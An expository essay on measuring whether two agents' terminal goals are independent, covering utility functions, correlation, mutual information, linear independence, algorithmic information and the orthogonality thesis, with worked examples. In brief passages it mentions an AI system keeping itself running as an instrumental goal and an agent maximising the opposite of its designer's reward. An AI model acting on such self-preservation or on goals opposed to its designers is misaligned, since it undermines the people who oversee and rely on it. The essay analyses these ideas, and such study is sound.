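# Defining and measuring whether two agents' terminal goals are independent or correlated

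## Utility functions, correlation and mutual information

Two agents may want the same things, opposite things, or unrelated things. An agent is anything that chooses among options in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a firm, or an AI system. One way to compare two agents' goals precisely is to give each agent a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Correlation, independence and mutual information are the standard statistical tools for describing how the two sets of numbers are related.

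The question matters most where the agents have little shared history. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pointed out that an artificial mind need not care about food, injury, offspring or reputation, and that one can easily imagine an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay. People therefore cannot assume that an AI system they give work to has goals related to their own, or that AI systems from two developers have related goals when one checks the other's work.

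### Terminal and instrumental goals

An agent wants a terminal goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach a terminal goal. Bostrom calls terminal goals "final", but his later book never defines the term, according to the commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), which explains final goals as those toward which an agent tailors everything else it does. For example, most people seem to value survival for its own sake. An AI system might not, but it might still have an instrumental reason to keep itself running because, as Bostrom argues, an agent that is still around can usually do more for a goal that lies in the future.

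Comparing two agents' terminal goals requires separating them from their instrumental goals. Two people may both pursue money, one to build a hospital and the other to buy a yacht. The usual solution is to assign utilities to outcomes rather than to actions or possessions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats outcomes as the objects of non-instrumental preference and acts as the objects of instrumental preference. For example, a walker wants to end up dry and unburdened, and decides whether to take an umbrella on that basis. The description of an outcome must also include everything the agent cares about. "I have a bathing suit" leaves out too much, because the suit is worth more on a trip to the beach than on a trip to the tennis courts, so a better description is "I bring a bathing suit to the beach."

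### From gambles to a utility function

Suppose an agent ranks three holidays, with Amsterdam worst, Bangkok in the middle and Cardiff best. Any three increasing numbers can represent that ranking, so 0, 1, 2 works as well as 0, 1, 100. The ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the source of the example, describes a way to measure this that Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed. The method is to find the chance of Cardiff at which the agent is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery whose prizes are Amsterdam and Cardiff. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok's utility is therefore 3/4. This equals the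 lottery's expected utility, which is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability, here 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1.

Under risk, the gaps between utilities matter. If the walker faces a 0.6 chance of rain and assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 5 to staying dry with one and 0 to getting wet, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it behind has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella behind now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4.

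Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944 exactly when this construction works. An agent's preferences over lotteries have to satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
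- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this remains so after one mixes each of them with the same chance of some third prize. (This is a condition on a single agent's preferences and has nothing to do with the statistical independence described below.)

An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Buchak explains in *Decision Theory* that this is appealing in practice because an observer can recover the whole function from pairwise preferences, even if the agent cannot access it through introspection.

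Real people violate the axioms. In a version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais posed in the 1950s, someone draws one of 100 tickets. The safe option pays $2,400 on every ticket, and the gamble pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the safe option. But if the $2,400 on those 66 tickets is removed from both options, many people prefer the gamble. Switching violates the independence axiom because both options changed in the same way, and no utility function fits both choices. Any utility function for such an agent is therefore an approximation, and so is any comparison based on it.

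Even for an agent who satisfies every axiom, the theorem yields a family of utility functions rather than a single one. If the observer had set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would have been at 4, and each new number would be four times the old one plus one. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Buchak concludes that anything that changes under such a transformation, such as the location of zero, is not a real fact about the agent's utilities.

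A utility of 10 for Alice need not equal a utility of 10 for Bob. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to grades, where an A in differential equations need not equal an A in basket weaving. So a sound measure of how two agents' goals relate must give the same answer after either agent's utilities are rescaled or shifted. Subtracting one agent's utilities from the other's fails this test. An agent with utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 has the same preferences as one with 0, 10, 20, 30, yet their utilities differ by as much as 27.

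### Four outcomes and their correlation

The example for the rest of the discussion has two agents, H and A, and four outcomes, w, x, y and z.

| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A's utility | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The numbers represent each agent's preferences over gambles. H likes z best and w least, and the 2 under y means that H is indifferent between y for certain and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of z and a 1/3 chance of w. A likes x best and y least, and is indifferent between z for certain and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of x and a 1/3 chance of y.

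To apply statistics to the table, we treat the outcome as a random draw in which each outcome's probability is its weight, here 1/4. Each agent's utility is then a random variable, a number that depends on the draw. Different weights can produce a different correlation.

Covariance measures how much two random variables vary together. Orloff and Bloom, in *Covariance and Correlation*, give the example of giraffes' height and weight: when one is big, the other tends to be big. A variable's deviation is its value minus its average, and the covariance is the average, across outcomes, of the product of the two variables' deviations. H and A both have an average utility of 1.5. From w to z, H's deviations are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and A's are −0.5, 1.5, −1.5 and 0.5. The products are 0.75, −0.75, −0.75 and 0.75, so the covariance is 0.

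Correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A variable's standard deviation is the square root of its average squared deviation from the mean. Both agents' utilities have a standard deviation of √1.25, about 1.12, so the correlation between H and A is 0 / 1.25 = 0.

Multiplying A's utilities by 10 and adding 5 gives 15, 35, 5 and 25. The average becomes 20 and the deviations are ten times as large, but their products with H's deviations still cancel, so the covariance and the correlation both stay at zero. The same happens if one rescales H. When the correlation isn't zero, rescaling changes the covariance but not the size of the correlation. For example, a third agent with utilities 0, 2, 1, 3 has a covariance with H of 1 and a correlation of 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. Multiplying its utilities by 10 raises the covariance to 10, but it also raises the agent's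 standard deviation from 1.12 to 11.2, so the correlation is still 0.8. The general rule, which Levine lists in lecture notes for a statistics course, is that shifts don't affect a correlation and multipliers affect only its sign. A negative multiplier flips that sign, as it should, because multiplying a utility function by −1 reverses every preference.

The correlation between two agents' utilities lies between −1 and 1. It equals 1 exactly when, across the outcomes with positive weight, one agent's utility is a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this is also exactly when the two agents have the same preferences over gambles among those outcomes. A correlation of −1 means that each agent's preferences over these gambles are the reverse of the other's. If an agent is indifferent between all the outcomes, its utility has a standard deviation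 of zero and the correlation is undefined.

Values in the middle of the scale are harder to interpret. H and A have a correlation of 0, but their goals are far from unrelated. Of the six pairs of outcomes, they agree about three (both prefer x to w, z to w and z to y) and disagree about the other three, so the zero reflects a balance between agreement and conflict. The correlation also depends on the gaps between utilities as well as their order. Raising A's utility for x from 3 to 10 leaves A's ranking unchanged but lowers the correlation to about −0.20.

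### Independence, entropy and mutual information

Two random variables are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Course notes from UT Austin also give an equivalent condition, that the joint probability factorises, meaning the probability of any pair of values is the product of their separate probabilities. For example, two diners might face four equally likely lunches: hot and cheap, hot and expensive, cold and cheap, and cold and expensive. One diner cares only about heat and has utility 1 for a hot lunch and 0 for a cold one. The other cares only about price and has utility 1 for a cheap lunch and 0 for an expensive one. The probability that both have utility 1 is 1/4, which is 1/2 × 1/2, and the other three combinations work out the same way, so learning one diner's utility doesn't change the probabilities for the other's.

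Independence implies zero correlation, provided that both variables vary, since correlation is undefined for a constant. The covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, and for independent variables these are equal. For the diners, the average of the product is 1/4 and the product of the averages is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the covariance is zero.

Zero correlation does not imply independence. In a counterexample from MIT's *18.05 Lecture 19*, X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y is X squared. X determines Y completely, but the averages of X and XY are both 0, so the covariance is 0. This happens because correlation measures only the linear part of a relation, and this relation has no linear part. X could be the utility of someone who prefers a warmer room, and Y the utility of someone who dislikes only the middle setting of the thermostat.

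Mutual information detects dependence of any shape. It is defined using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A variable's entropy is the negative of the sum, over all its values, of each value's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A draw from four equally likely outcomes has 2 bits, and two yes-or-no questions can identify the result. A fair six-sided die has about 2.58 bits.

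Latham and Roudi (2009), in *Mutual information*, describe the quantity as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing the other. In symbols,

I(X;Y) = entropy of X − entropy of X given Y.

Course notes from UMass Amherst use the example of a die, where X is the roll and Y is whether it is even or odd. The entropy of X is 2.58 bits. Learning Y leaves three equally likely faces, with an entropy of 1.58 bits, so the mutual information is 1 bit. The mutual information between the rolls of two separate dice is 0. Mutual information can also be calculated by adding up p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] over all pairs of values. If the variables are independent, the fraction is 1 in every term, so its logarithm is 0. Mutual information is never negative and is the same in both directions. It is zero exactly when the variables are independent, as TU Berlin's *Mutual Information*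 also states. In the earlier example of a variable and its square, the mutual information is about 0.92 bits even though the correlation is 0.

Unlike subtraction, mutual information does not change when a utility function is rescaled or shifted, because the probabilities of the outcomes stay the same. But it also stays the same under any relabelling that keeps different values different, including one that reverses an agent's preferences. In the table, each of H's utilities determines A's. If H's utility is 2, for example, the outcome must be y, so A's utility must be 0. The mutual information between the two utility functions is therefore 2 bits, the most that four equally likely outcomes allow. H would also share 2 bits with an exact copy of itself or with an agent that wanted the precise opposite. These figures all assume that both utility functions are already known. Whether learning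 H's goals would help someone guess A's, which is another thing people mean when they ask if goals are independent, depends on how the two agents came to have those goals.

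## Choosing which relation between goals to measure

Someone who asks whether two agents' goals are independent may mean one of three things. They may know both utility functions and want to know whether outcomes that are good for one agent tend to be good for the other. They may not know the goals yet and want to know whether learning one would help them guess the other. Or they may be asking about the content of the goals, for example whether anything could please one agent and leave the other indifferent. The answers can differ for the same two agents. Two goals can turn out to be exactly opposed even if learning one would not have helped anyone guess the other, and they can have zero correlation across outcomes even if learning one would be enough to work out the other.

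### Two known utility functions

An observer who knows both utility functions can calculate their correlation over outcomes. The correlation is useful when H wants to know whether changes that A likes also tend to be good for H, though the answer holds only for the weights chosen for the outcomes.

Mutual information detects nonlinear relations as well as linear ones, but for two fixed functions it mostly measures how finely they distinguish between outcomes, not whether they favor the same ones. In the four-outcome table, H and A have 2 bits of mutual information, the maximum possible, because each function gives every outcome a different value, even though their correlation is 0.

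The 2 bits arise only because each utility value identifies the outcome, regardless of what the agents want. There are 24 ways to assign A's four utilities to the four outcomes, with correlations from −1 to 1, and all of them give 2 bits. With a million equally likely outcomes and no ties, any two agents would share about 20 bits.

Ties between outcomes can lower the mutual information, but then it depends on trivial details. The two diners, one of whom cares only about heat and the other only about price, had independent utilities over four equally likely lunches, so their mutual information was 0 bits. Suppose the first diner also cares slightly about price, so that a cheap lunch adds 0.01 to that diner's utility. The first diner's utilities for the four lunches are now 1.01, 1, 0.01 and 0. Each value identifies the lunch and therefore whether it is cheap, so the mutual information jumps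 to 1 bit. The correlation rises only from 0 to 0.01, which reflects the small change much better.

An analyst can remove the effect by grouping the utilities, for example by recording only whether each outcome is above or below average for each agent. From w to z, H's utilities become low, low, high, high and A's become low, high, low, high. Every combination occurs once, so the mutual information falls from 2 bits to 0. But the result depends on the grouping. The mutual information is 0.12 bits if the analyst records only whether each outcome is H's worst and whether it is A's best. For two known utility functions over a list of outcomes, the correlation is usually the better summary.

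### Goals the agents might have

Mutual information is more useful when the goals are uncertain. The observer then needs a joint goal distribution, which assigns a probability P(u,v) to each pair of utility functions the two agents might have. The goals are independent if P(u,v) = P(u)P(v) for every pair. Otherwise, the mutual information is the number of bits that learning one agent's whole utility function gives, on average, about the other's.

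In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use mutual information to measure how much a designer's true reward function shares with the proxy that an AI agent maximises. Both functions assign numbers to outcomes, so they serve as utility functions here, and the model treats both as random. If the agent learns about the designer's preferences only through a message of k bits, such as a compressed file of human choices, its proxy can share at most k bits of information with the true reward function. Marklund and colleagues call a reward function uninformed if it shares no information with the designer's preferences or with the environment. Their example is a reward model that is a randomly initialised neural network and has received no human feedback.

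Goals can be independent under the joint distribution even if no possible pair of agents has a correlation near zero. Suppose two flatmates each want their room either as warm as possible or as cold as possible, with utilities linear in temperature. If a separate fair coin toss decides each preference, one flatmate's goal gives no information about the other's, yet the correlation between their utilities is always either 1 or -1. Conversely, the diners' goals can be dependent even though their utilities are uncorrelated. Suppose a booking system always seats one person who cares only about heat with one who cares only about price, and an observer doesn't know which is which. Their utilities have a correlation of 0 over the four lunches, but if the observer learns one diner's goal, they also know the other's.

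| How the pair comes about | Mutual information between the goals | Correlation over outcomes for the actual pair |
|---|---|---|
| Separate coin tosses choose warm or cold | 0 bits | 1 or −1 |
| One coin toss gives both flatmates the same preference | 1 bit | 1 |
| One coin toss gives them opposite preferences | 1 bit | −1 |
| The booking system seats a heat diner with a price diner | 1 bit | 0 |

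Whether two agents' goals count as independent also depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose that in a cold country each person has a 90% chance of preferring a warm room, regardless of what others prefer. Two flatmates there agree with probability 0.82, and their average correlation is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, but their goals are independent because an observer who knows the country learns nothing about one flatmate from the other. Now suppose there is also a hot country where the chance is 10%, and the observer thinks each country equally likely. One flatmate's preference is then evidence about the country, and so about the other flatmate's preference, and the mutual information is 0.32 bits. A claim that two AI systems have independent goals therefore needs to specify what the observer knows. The goals might be independent for an observer who knows that both systems learned from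 human text, and dependent for one who doesn't.

Independent draws of richer goals usually give correlations strictly between −1 and 1. If A's utilities of 0 to 3 fall on the four outcomes in random order, the average correlation with H is 0, but only 2 of the 24 orders give exactly 0, and 10 give a correlation of at least 0.6 in absolute value. A correlation of 0.6 over four outcomes is therefore weak evidence that two goals have a common source. With n equally weighted outcomes, the standard deviation of such correlations is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.58 for four outcomes and 0.03 for a thousand.

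### Why the number of bits needs a sign

The two middle rows of the table have the same mutual information, although one pair of flatmates would be happy together and the other would fight over the thermostat. The same problem appears with utilities that follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. If their correlation is ρ, learning one multiplies the variance of the other by 1 − ρ². A normal variable's entropy changes by half the base-2 logarithm of any factor that multiplies its variance, so the mutual information is

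I = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²).

The mutual information is −½ log₂(0.75), or 0.21 bits, for both ρ = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, because the formula contains only the square of ρ. Correlations of 0.9 and −0.9 both give 1.20 bits. The figure grows without limit as the goals become identical (ρ approaches 1) or exactly opposed (ρ approaches −1), since in both cases one utility determines the other to any number of decimal places.

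Marklund and colleagues point out that an agent that maximised the negative of the designer's true reward function would typically produce far worse results for the designer than one that maximised the best uninformed reward function. Yet the negative shares all of its information with the true reward function, while the uninformed one shares none. Ranking possible AI agents by shared information alone would therefore tie the worst agent with the best. They also prove a lower bound on the information a safe proxy needs, but for the same reason, a proxy can meet that bound and still be unsafe.

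Independence is therefore the midpoint between agreement and opposition, even though zero is the lowest possible mutual information. A report that two agents' goals share 0.21 bits should also say whether the goals tend to agree or conflict. If both functions are known, the sign of their correlation shows this. Under a joint goal distribution, the average correlation across possible pairs can also show it, as can the probability that the agents agree about a particular choice. Some relations have no single sign. If A shares H's preferences about food but reverses H's preferences about housing, the correlation may be 0, and it is more informative to report the two areas separately.

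### Linear independence and independent prospects

Logical independence depends on what the goals are, not on any probabilities. Harris uses the term differently in experiments with Simon Suo on simulated agents, calling two utility functions logically independent when they share no mutual information.

The most precise version comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem about a planner who ranks lotteries on behalf of a group. Suppose the planner and all the individuals satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. The planner's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, plus a constant.

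The theorem doesn't always determine unique weights. If Alice and Bob have identical utility functions and the planner's is twice Alice's, the weights could be 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 3 and −1, so we can't tell from the planner's preferences how much weight Bob gets. *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2008) describes the condition that removes this ambiguity, Independent Prospects. It requires that for every individual there is a pair of lotteries such that the individual prefers one to the other and everyone else is indifferent.

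H and A meet the condition. H is indifferent between y for certain and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of z and a 1/3 chance of w. A values y at 0 and the gamble at 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, so switching from y to the gamble helps A without hurting H. A is indifferent between z for certain and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of x and a 1/3 chance of y. H values z at 3 and this second gamble at 4/3, so switching from the gamble to z helps H without hurting A.

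The condition is easier to see on a graph where each outcome is a point, with H's utility on the horizontal axis and A's on the vertical axis. The four points (0,1), (1,3), (3,2) and (2,0) are the corners of a tilted square, and the lotteries over them fill it. Moving straight up or down inside the square changes A's utility but not H's. If A were a copy of H, all the points would lie on a rising line, and if A wanted the exact opposite, they would lie on a falling line. In both cases, any change in one agent's utility would also change the other's. d'Aspremont and Mongin state the condition similarly, requiring the range of the utility functions to have full dimension.

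The algebraic counterpart is linear independence. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) defines utility functions as linearly independent if no weighted combination of them is constant across all outcomes, except the one in which every weight is zero. Changing a function's scale or starting point does not affect whether the condition holds. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, call this condition affine independence and prove that, for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, it is equivalent to Independent Prospects. They also restate Peter Fishburn's result that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem are unique exactly when the condition holds.

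The equivalence relies on lotteries. Coulhon and Mongin point out that two functions can be affinely independent even if they always increase together, in which case no switch between certain outcomes changes only one of them. Suppose two people's utilities for m dollars are m and the square root of m, so both always prefer more money. Replacing $25 with an even chance of $0 or $100 raises the first person's expected utility from 25 to 50 but leaves the second's at 5. Whether two goals count as independent can therefore depend on whether the agents ever face gambles.

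Linear independence is a very weak test of whether two agents are in conflict. If neither agent is indifferent to everything, their utility functions are linearly independent unless one is a multiple of the other plus a constant, which means a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 if every outcome has positive weight. An agent with utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3.01 has a correlation with H of more than 0.99999, but the two functions are linearly independent. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which discusses what utility function to give a powerful AI that acts for humanity, notes that even terrorists who hate the reader's freedom have utility functions that are linearly independent of the reader's, because they care a little about something other than the opposite of what the reader wants.

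With three or more agents, checking each pair for linear independence isn't enough. For example, a third diner might like heat and cheapness equally, with a utility of 2 for a hot, cheap lunch, 1 for a lunch with only one of those qualities and 0 for a cold, expensive one. Any two of the three diners have linearly independent utilities, but the third diner's utility is the sum of the others', so nothing can affect that diner alone. Coulhon and Mongin show that a planner can restore unique weights by dropping individuals until the rest are independent. Here any one of the three could be dropped, and Coulhon and Mongin doubt that the choice is as harmless as it might seem.

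### How much of one goal's description the other supplies

Linear independence gives a yes or no. A graded alternative uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces x. The algorithmic mutual information between two objects is the saving from having one of them when describing the other. The survey *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) defines it as

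I(x:y) = K(x) − K(x | y*),

where y* is the shortest program for y and the last term is the length of the shortest program that produces x with y* as input. The saving is the same in both directions, up to a constant. No probabilities enter the definition, so it applies to two particular goals even if nobody can say what population they came from. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* suggests that for individual objects this kind of information may be even more fundamental than it is for random sources.

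If separate coin tosses decide whether H assigns each of a million outcomes a utility of 0 or 1, the shortest description of H's goal will almost certainly be about a million bits long. If further coin tosses decide A's utilities, knowing H's goal will almost certainly not help to describe A's. If A's utilities are the exact opposite of H's, A's goal can be described by taking H's and swapping every 0 and 1, so the two goals share about a million bits. Identical goals would share about as many, so algorithmic mutual information also has no sign to show whether goals agree or oppose each other. If A copies H on the first half of the outcomes and reverses H on the second half, the correlation is close to 0, but the goals still share about a million bits.

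Goals can also share bits without sharing an aim. *Information Distance* (2010) distinguishes mutual information from common information, which is a third object that is easy to compute from either of the two, and notes that common information can be very low even when mutual information is large. If A copies H's million values but gets a random 10% of them wrong, the goals share about 531,000 bits and have a correlation of about 0.8. Yet there is no sizeable list of values that one could work out from either goal alone, so the goals do not consist of a common 531,000-bit part plus a private remainder for each agent. Realistic goals can also share bits because they concern the same thing. For example, descriptions of "more hospitals" and "fewer hospitals" both have to explain what a hospital is.

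A large overlap between two goals can indicate a common origin. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves that no procedure, deterministic or random, can reliably create from nothing an object that has high mutual information with a given object. So if two long, detailed goals share a lot of information, one probably came from the other, or both came from the same source, such as the same training data. Two short goals can't provide this kind of evidence, because the paper also shows that two objects can't share more information than the simpler one contains, up to a constant.

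Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no program can compute K(x) for every x. The constants also depend on the programming language, and for a table of four utilities they would be larger than the quantity being measured. Algorithmic mutual information is closer to ordinary mutual information when the descriptions are long. *Algorithmic information theory* proves that if a computable probability distribution generates the pairs, the average algorithmic mutual information is close to the ordinary mutual information, with a margin that depends on the distribution's complexity. The two measures therefore nearly agree on average when a simple process gives two agents complicated goals.

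### Two utilities that depend on the same variable

Suppose one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. Their utilities are logically related, because both are functions of the number of bicycles. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use this example in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, where they model groups of agents with causal games, which are diagrams of strategic situations whose arrows show what influences what. Such diagrams usually have a separate node for each agent's utility, which would make the two utilities look like separate effects of the number of bicycles. The logical relation between them also violates the models' assumption that each causal mechanism is independent of the others. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define utilities as functions of the variables in the diagram and don't give them their own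 nodes.

This affects how to interpret a strong correlation between goals. If the two bicycle agents' utilities are linear in the number of bicycles, their correlation is −1, even if the agents have never met or influenced each other. This holds in any world where the number of bicycles varies.

The diners' utilities, by contrast, depend on separate variables. Their correlation was 0 only because hot and cold lunches were equally likely to be cheap. Suppose that in another canteen 40% of lunches are hot and expensive, 40% are cold and cheap, and the other two kinds make up 10% each. The diners' correlation there is −0.6, although neither has changed what they want. A new menu could bring it back to 0 or make it positive. Before concluding that two agents' goals conflict, it is therefore worth checking which variables each utility function depends on and whether the conflict disappears under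 other plausible outcome weights, which would mean it came from the circumstances.

### Utility independence within one agent

Decision analysts use "utility independence" for a property of a single agent's preferences over outcomes with several attributes, such as health and wealth. Shoham's *Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (1997) adapts a definition from Keeney and Raiffa, in which one attribute is utility independent of another if the agent's preferences over lotteries on the first don't depend on the level of the second. In Shoham's example, someone has a utility of 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for being only healthy, 1 for being only wealthy and 0 for being neither. This person prefers health whether rich or poor, and wealth whether well or ill, so each attribute is utility independent of the other.

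The two attributes still interact. A lottery with an equal chance of all four combinations has an expected utility of 2. A lottery with an even chance of having both or neither has an expected utility of 2.5, even though each lottery gives a 1/2 chance of health and a 1/2 chance of wealth. If having both had a utility of 3, the two lotteries would be equally good. The attributes would then satisfy a stronger condition called additive independence, under which only the separate probabilities for each attribute matter.

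Keeney and Raiffa compare the role of utility independence to that of independence in probability theory, but Shoham argues that this comparison is misleading. He distinguishes between asking what beef is worth to John given a fact about the meal, such as that the starter was salmon mousse, and asking what it is worth given a fact about John's preferences, such as that he is a vegetarian. The standard theory deals with facts about the meal. For facts about preferences, Shoham proposes an alternative that follows the rules of probability. If a Ford provides 0.7 of someone's total satisfaction, a Maserati 0.2 and a Rolls-Royce 0.1, learning that this person gets no pleasure from British cars raises the Ford's share to 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. The Ford would have been independent of that information if its share had stayed at 0.7.

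Both definitions concern the parts of one agent's utility function, so neither describes how two agents' goals relate. An exact copy of the person in the health example would also satisfy utility independence, and so would someone with exactly the opposite preferences.

### Matching the question to the measure

| Practical question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Do outcomes that are better for A tend to be better or worse for H? | Correlation over outcomes, reported with the outcome weights |
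| Would learning one agent's goal help to predict the other's? | Mutual information under a joint goal distribution, reported with a sign, such as that of the average correlation |
| Could some change affect one agent and leave the others indifferent? | Linear independence, or Independent Prospects if the agents face lotteries |
| How much shorter does one goal make the description of the other? | Algorithmic mutual information, which can only be estimated and has no sign |
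| Would a conflict between the goals survive a change in circumstances? | A comparison of the variables that each utility function depends on, and the correlation under other outcome weights |
| Do one agent's preferences about health depend on that agent's wealth? | Utility independence, which says nothing about a second agent |

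## What the orthogonality thesis says about the relation between agents' goals

An observer who doesn't know what two agents want needs a joint probability distribution over their goals, and a basis for choosing its probabilities. For AI systems, people often start from the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's 2012 claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The name comes from a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, on which nearly every point stands for a possible agent. The thesis concerns the intelligence and goal of a single agent, and it is about which agents are possible rather than which are likely, so it doesn't imply that two AI systems will have unrelated goals.

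Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. This man prefers great suffering on a future Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considers the preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner and therefore highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

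Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build.

### Stronger and weaker versions

The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the thesis but calls it false if taken literally. Counterexamples include an agent that wants to be much less efficient and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He therefore limits the thesis to goals that are simple enough to use and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence, and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any of them. For agents that people could build, he defends only the weaker claim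 that high intelligence constrains an agent's possible final goals very little.

One of Armstrong's arguments uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the results of different decisions. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. The human-level AI would ask about each of its options and choose the one that served its goal best, so the combined system would be a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who thinks that superintelligent agents can have only certain goals must therefore think that nobody can build such an oracle.

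In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that for any achievable goal, there is at least one possible agent that pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent doesn't need to be complicated, inefficient or confused, because pursuing a goal is only as hard as working out how to achieve it. For example, if aliens offered people a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty planning how to make a lot of paperclips, so an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to plan at least as well.

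Other writers use "strong" differently. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, define the strong thesis as the claim that almost any intelligence level and goal are compatible in every environment. Their weak thesis is that for almost any such pair there are some environments where the two are compatible. The blog post *Orthogonality is expensive* separates the claim that people can build an AI for any goal from the claim that a single AI can switch between arbitrary goals while it is running. None of these versions is about how one agent's goal compares with another's.

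### Three claims that are easy to confuse

An observer who wants a joint goal distribution has to keep three claims apart:

- Almost any combination of intelligence and goal is possible. This is the orthogonality thesis.
- Intelligence and goals are statistically independent among the agents that will exist, so learning how intelligent an agent is doesn't change the probabilities for its goal.
- Two agents' goals are independent of each other.

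The orthogonality thesis implies neither of the claims about probability. Suppose 99% of highly intelligent agents want more forest and 99% of less intelligent ones want more farmland. All four combinations of intelligence and goal exist, yet someone who knows an agent's intelligence can guess its goal correctly 99% of the time. The thesis also doesn't specify how two agents' goals are related. Every agent that ever exists could be a copy of a single original and share its goal, even though a huge range of other agents was possible.

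The forum post *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that people often defend the modest claim that almost no pairing of intelligence and motivation is logically inconsistent, then, without noticing, reason as if the two had almost no relationship. The post attributes this partly to the name, because "orthogonality" isn't normally a statistical concept and so has no natural statistical interpretation. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the more careful claim that high capability doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. That is a reason not to assume that an AI system is benevolent, but it doesn't provide probabilities for what the system wants instead.

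### A common cause: shared training data

Even if agents' intelligence is statistically independent of their goals, two agents' goals may not be independent of each other. Suppose two agents learn from the same data, which is equally likely to be of either of two kinds. One kind typically produces an agent that wants more forest, and the other an agent that wants more farmland. Given the data, each agent independently ends up with the typical goal with probability 0.9 and the other goal with probability 0.1. A separate coin toss decides whether each agent is highly intelligent.

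Intelligence has nothing to do with goals here. An agent wants more forest with probability 1/2, whether it is highly intelligent or not. But the two agents both get the typical goal with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and both get the other one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. They therefore share a goal with probability 0.82, compared with 0.5 if their goals were independent. The joint goal distribution is:

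| | Second agent wants forest | Second agent wants farmland |
|---|---|---|
| First agent wants forest | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| First agent wants farmland | 0.09 | 0.41 |

The data takes the place of the country in the flatmates example, so the mutual information is again 0.32 bits. If 1 stands for forest and 0 for farmland, the covariance between the agents' goals is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 and each variance is 0.25, so the correlation is 0.64.

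The 0.64 describes which goals the agents have, and it may differ from the average correlation between their utilities over outcomes. The two figures are equal if the goals are exact opposites, as the flatmates' were. If the goals instead have a correlation of 0 over outcomes, the average is 0.82, because the agents either agree completely or have uncorrelated utilities.

The result depends heavily on how reliably the data determines the goal. If each agent gets the typical goal with probability q, the correlation between the agents' goals is (2q − 1)². At q = 0.7 the correlation is 0.16. At q = 0.6 it is 0.04, the agents share a goal with probability 0.52, and the mutual information is about 0.001 bits. A common cause with a weak effect on each agent creates almost no dependence between their goals.

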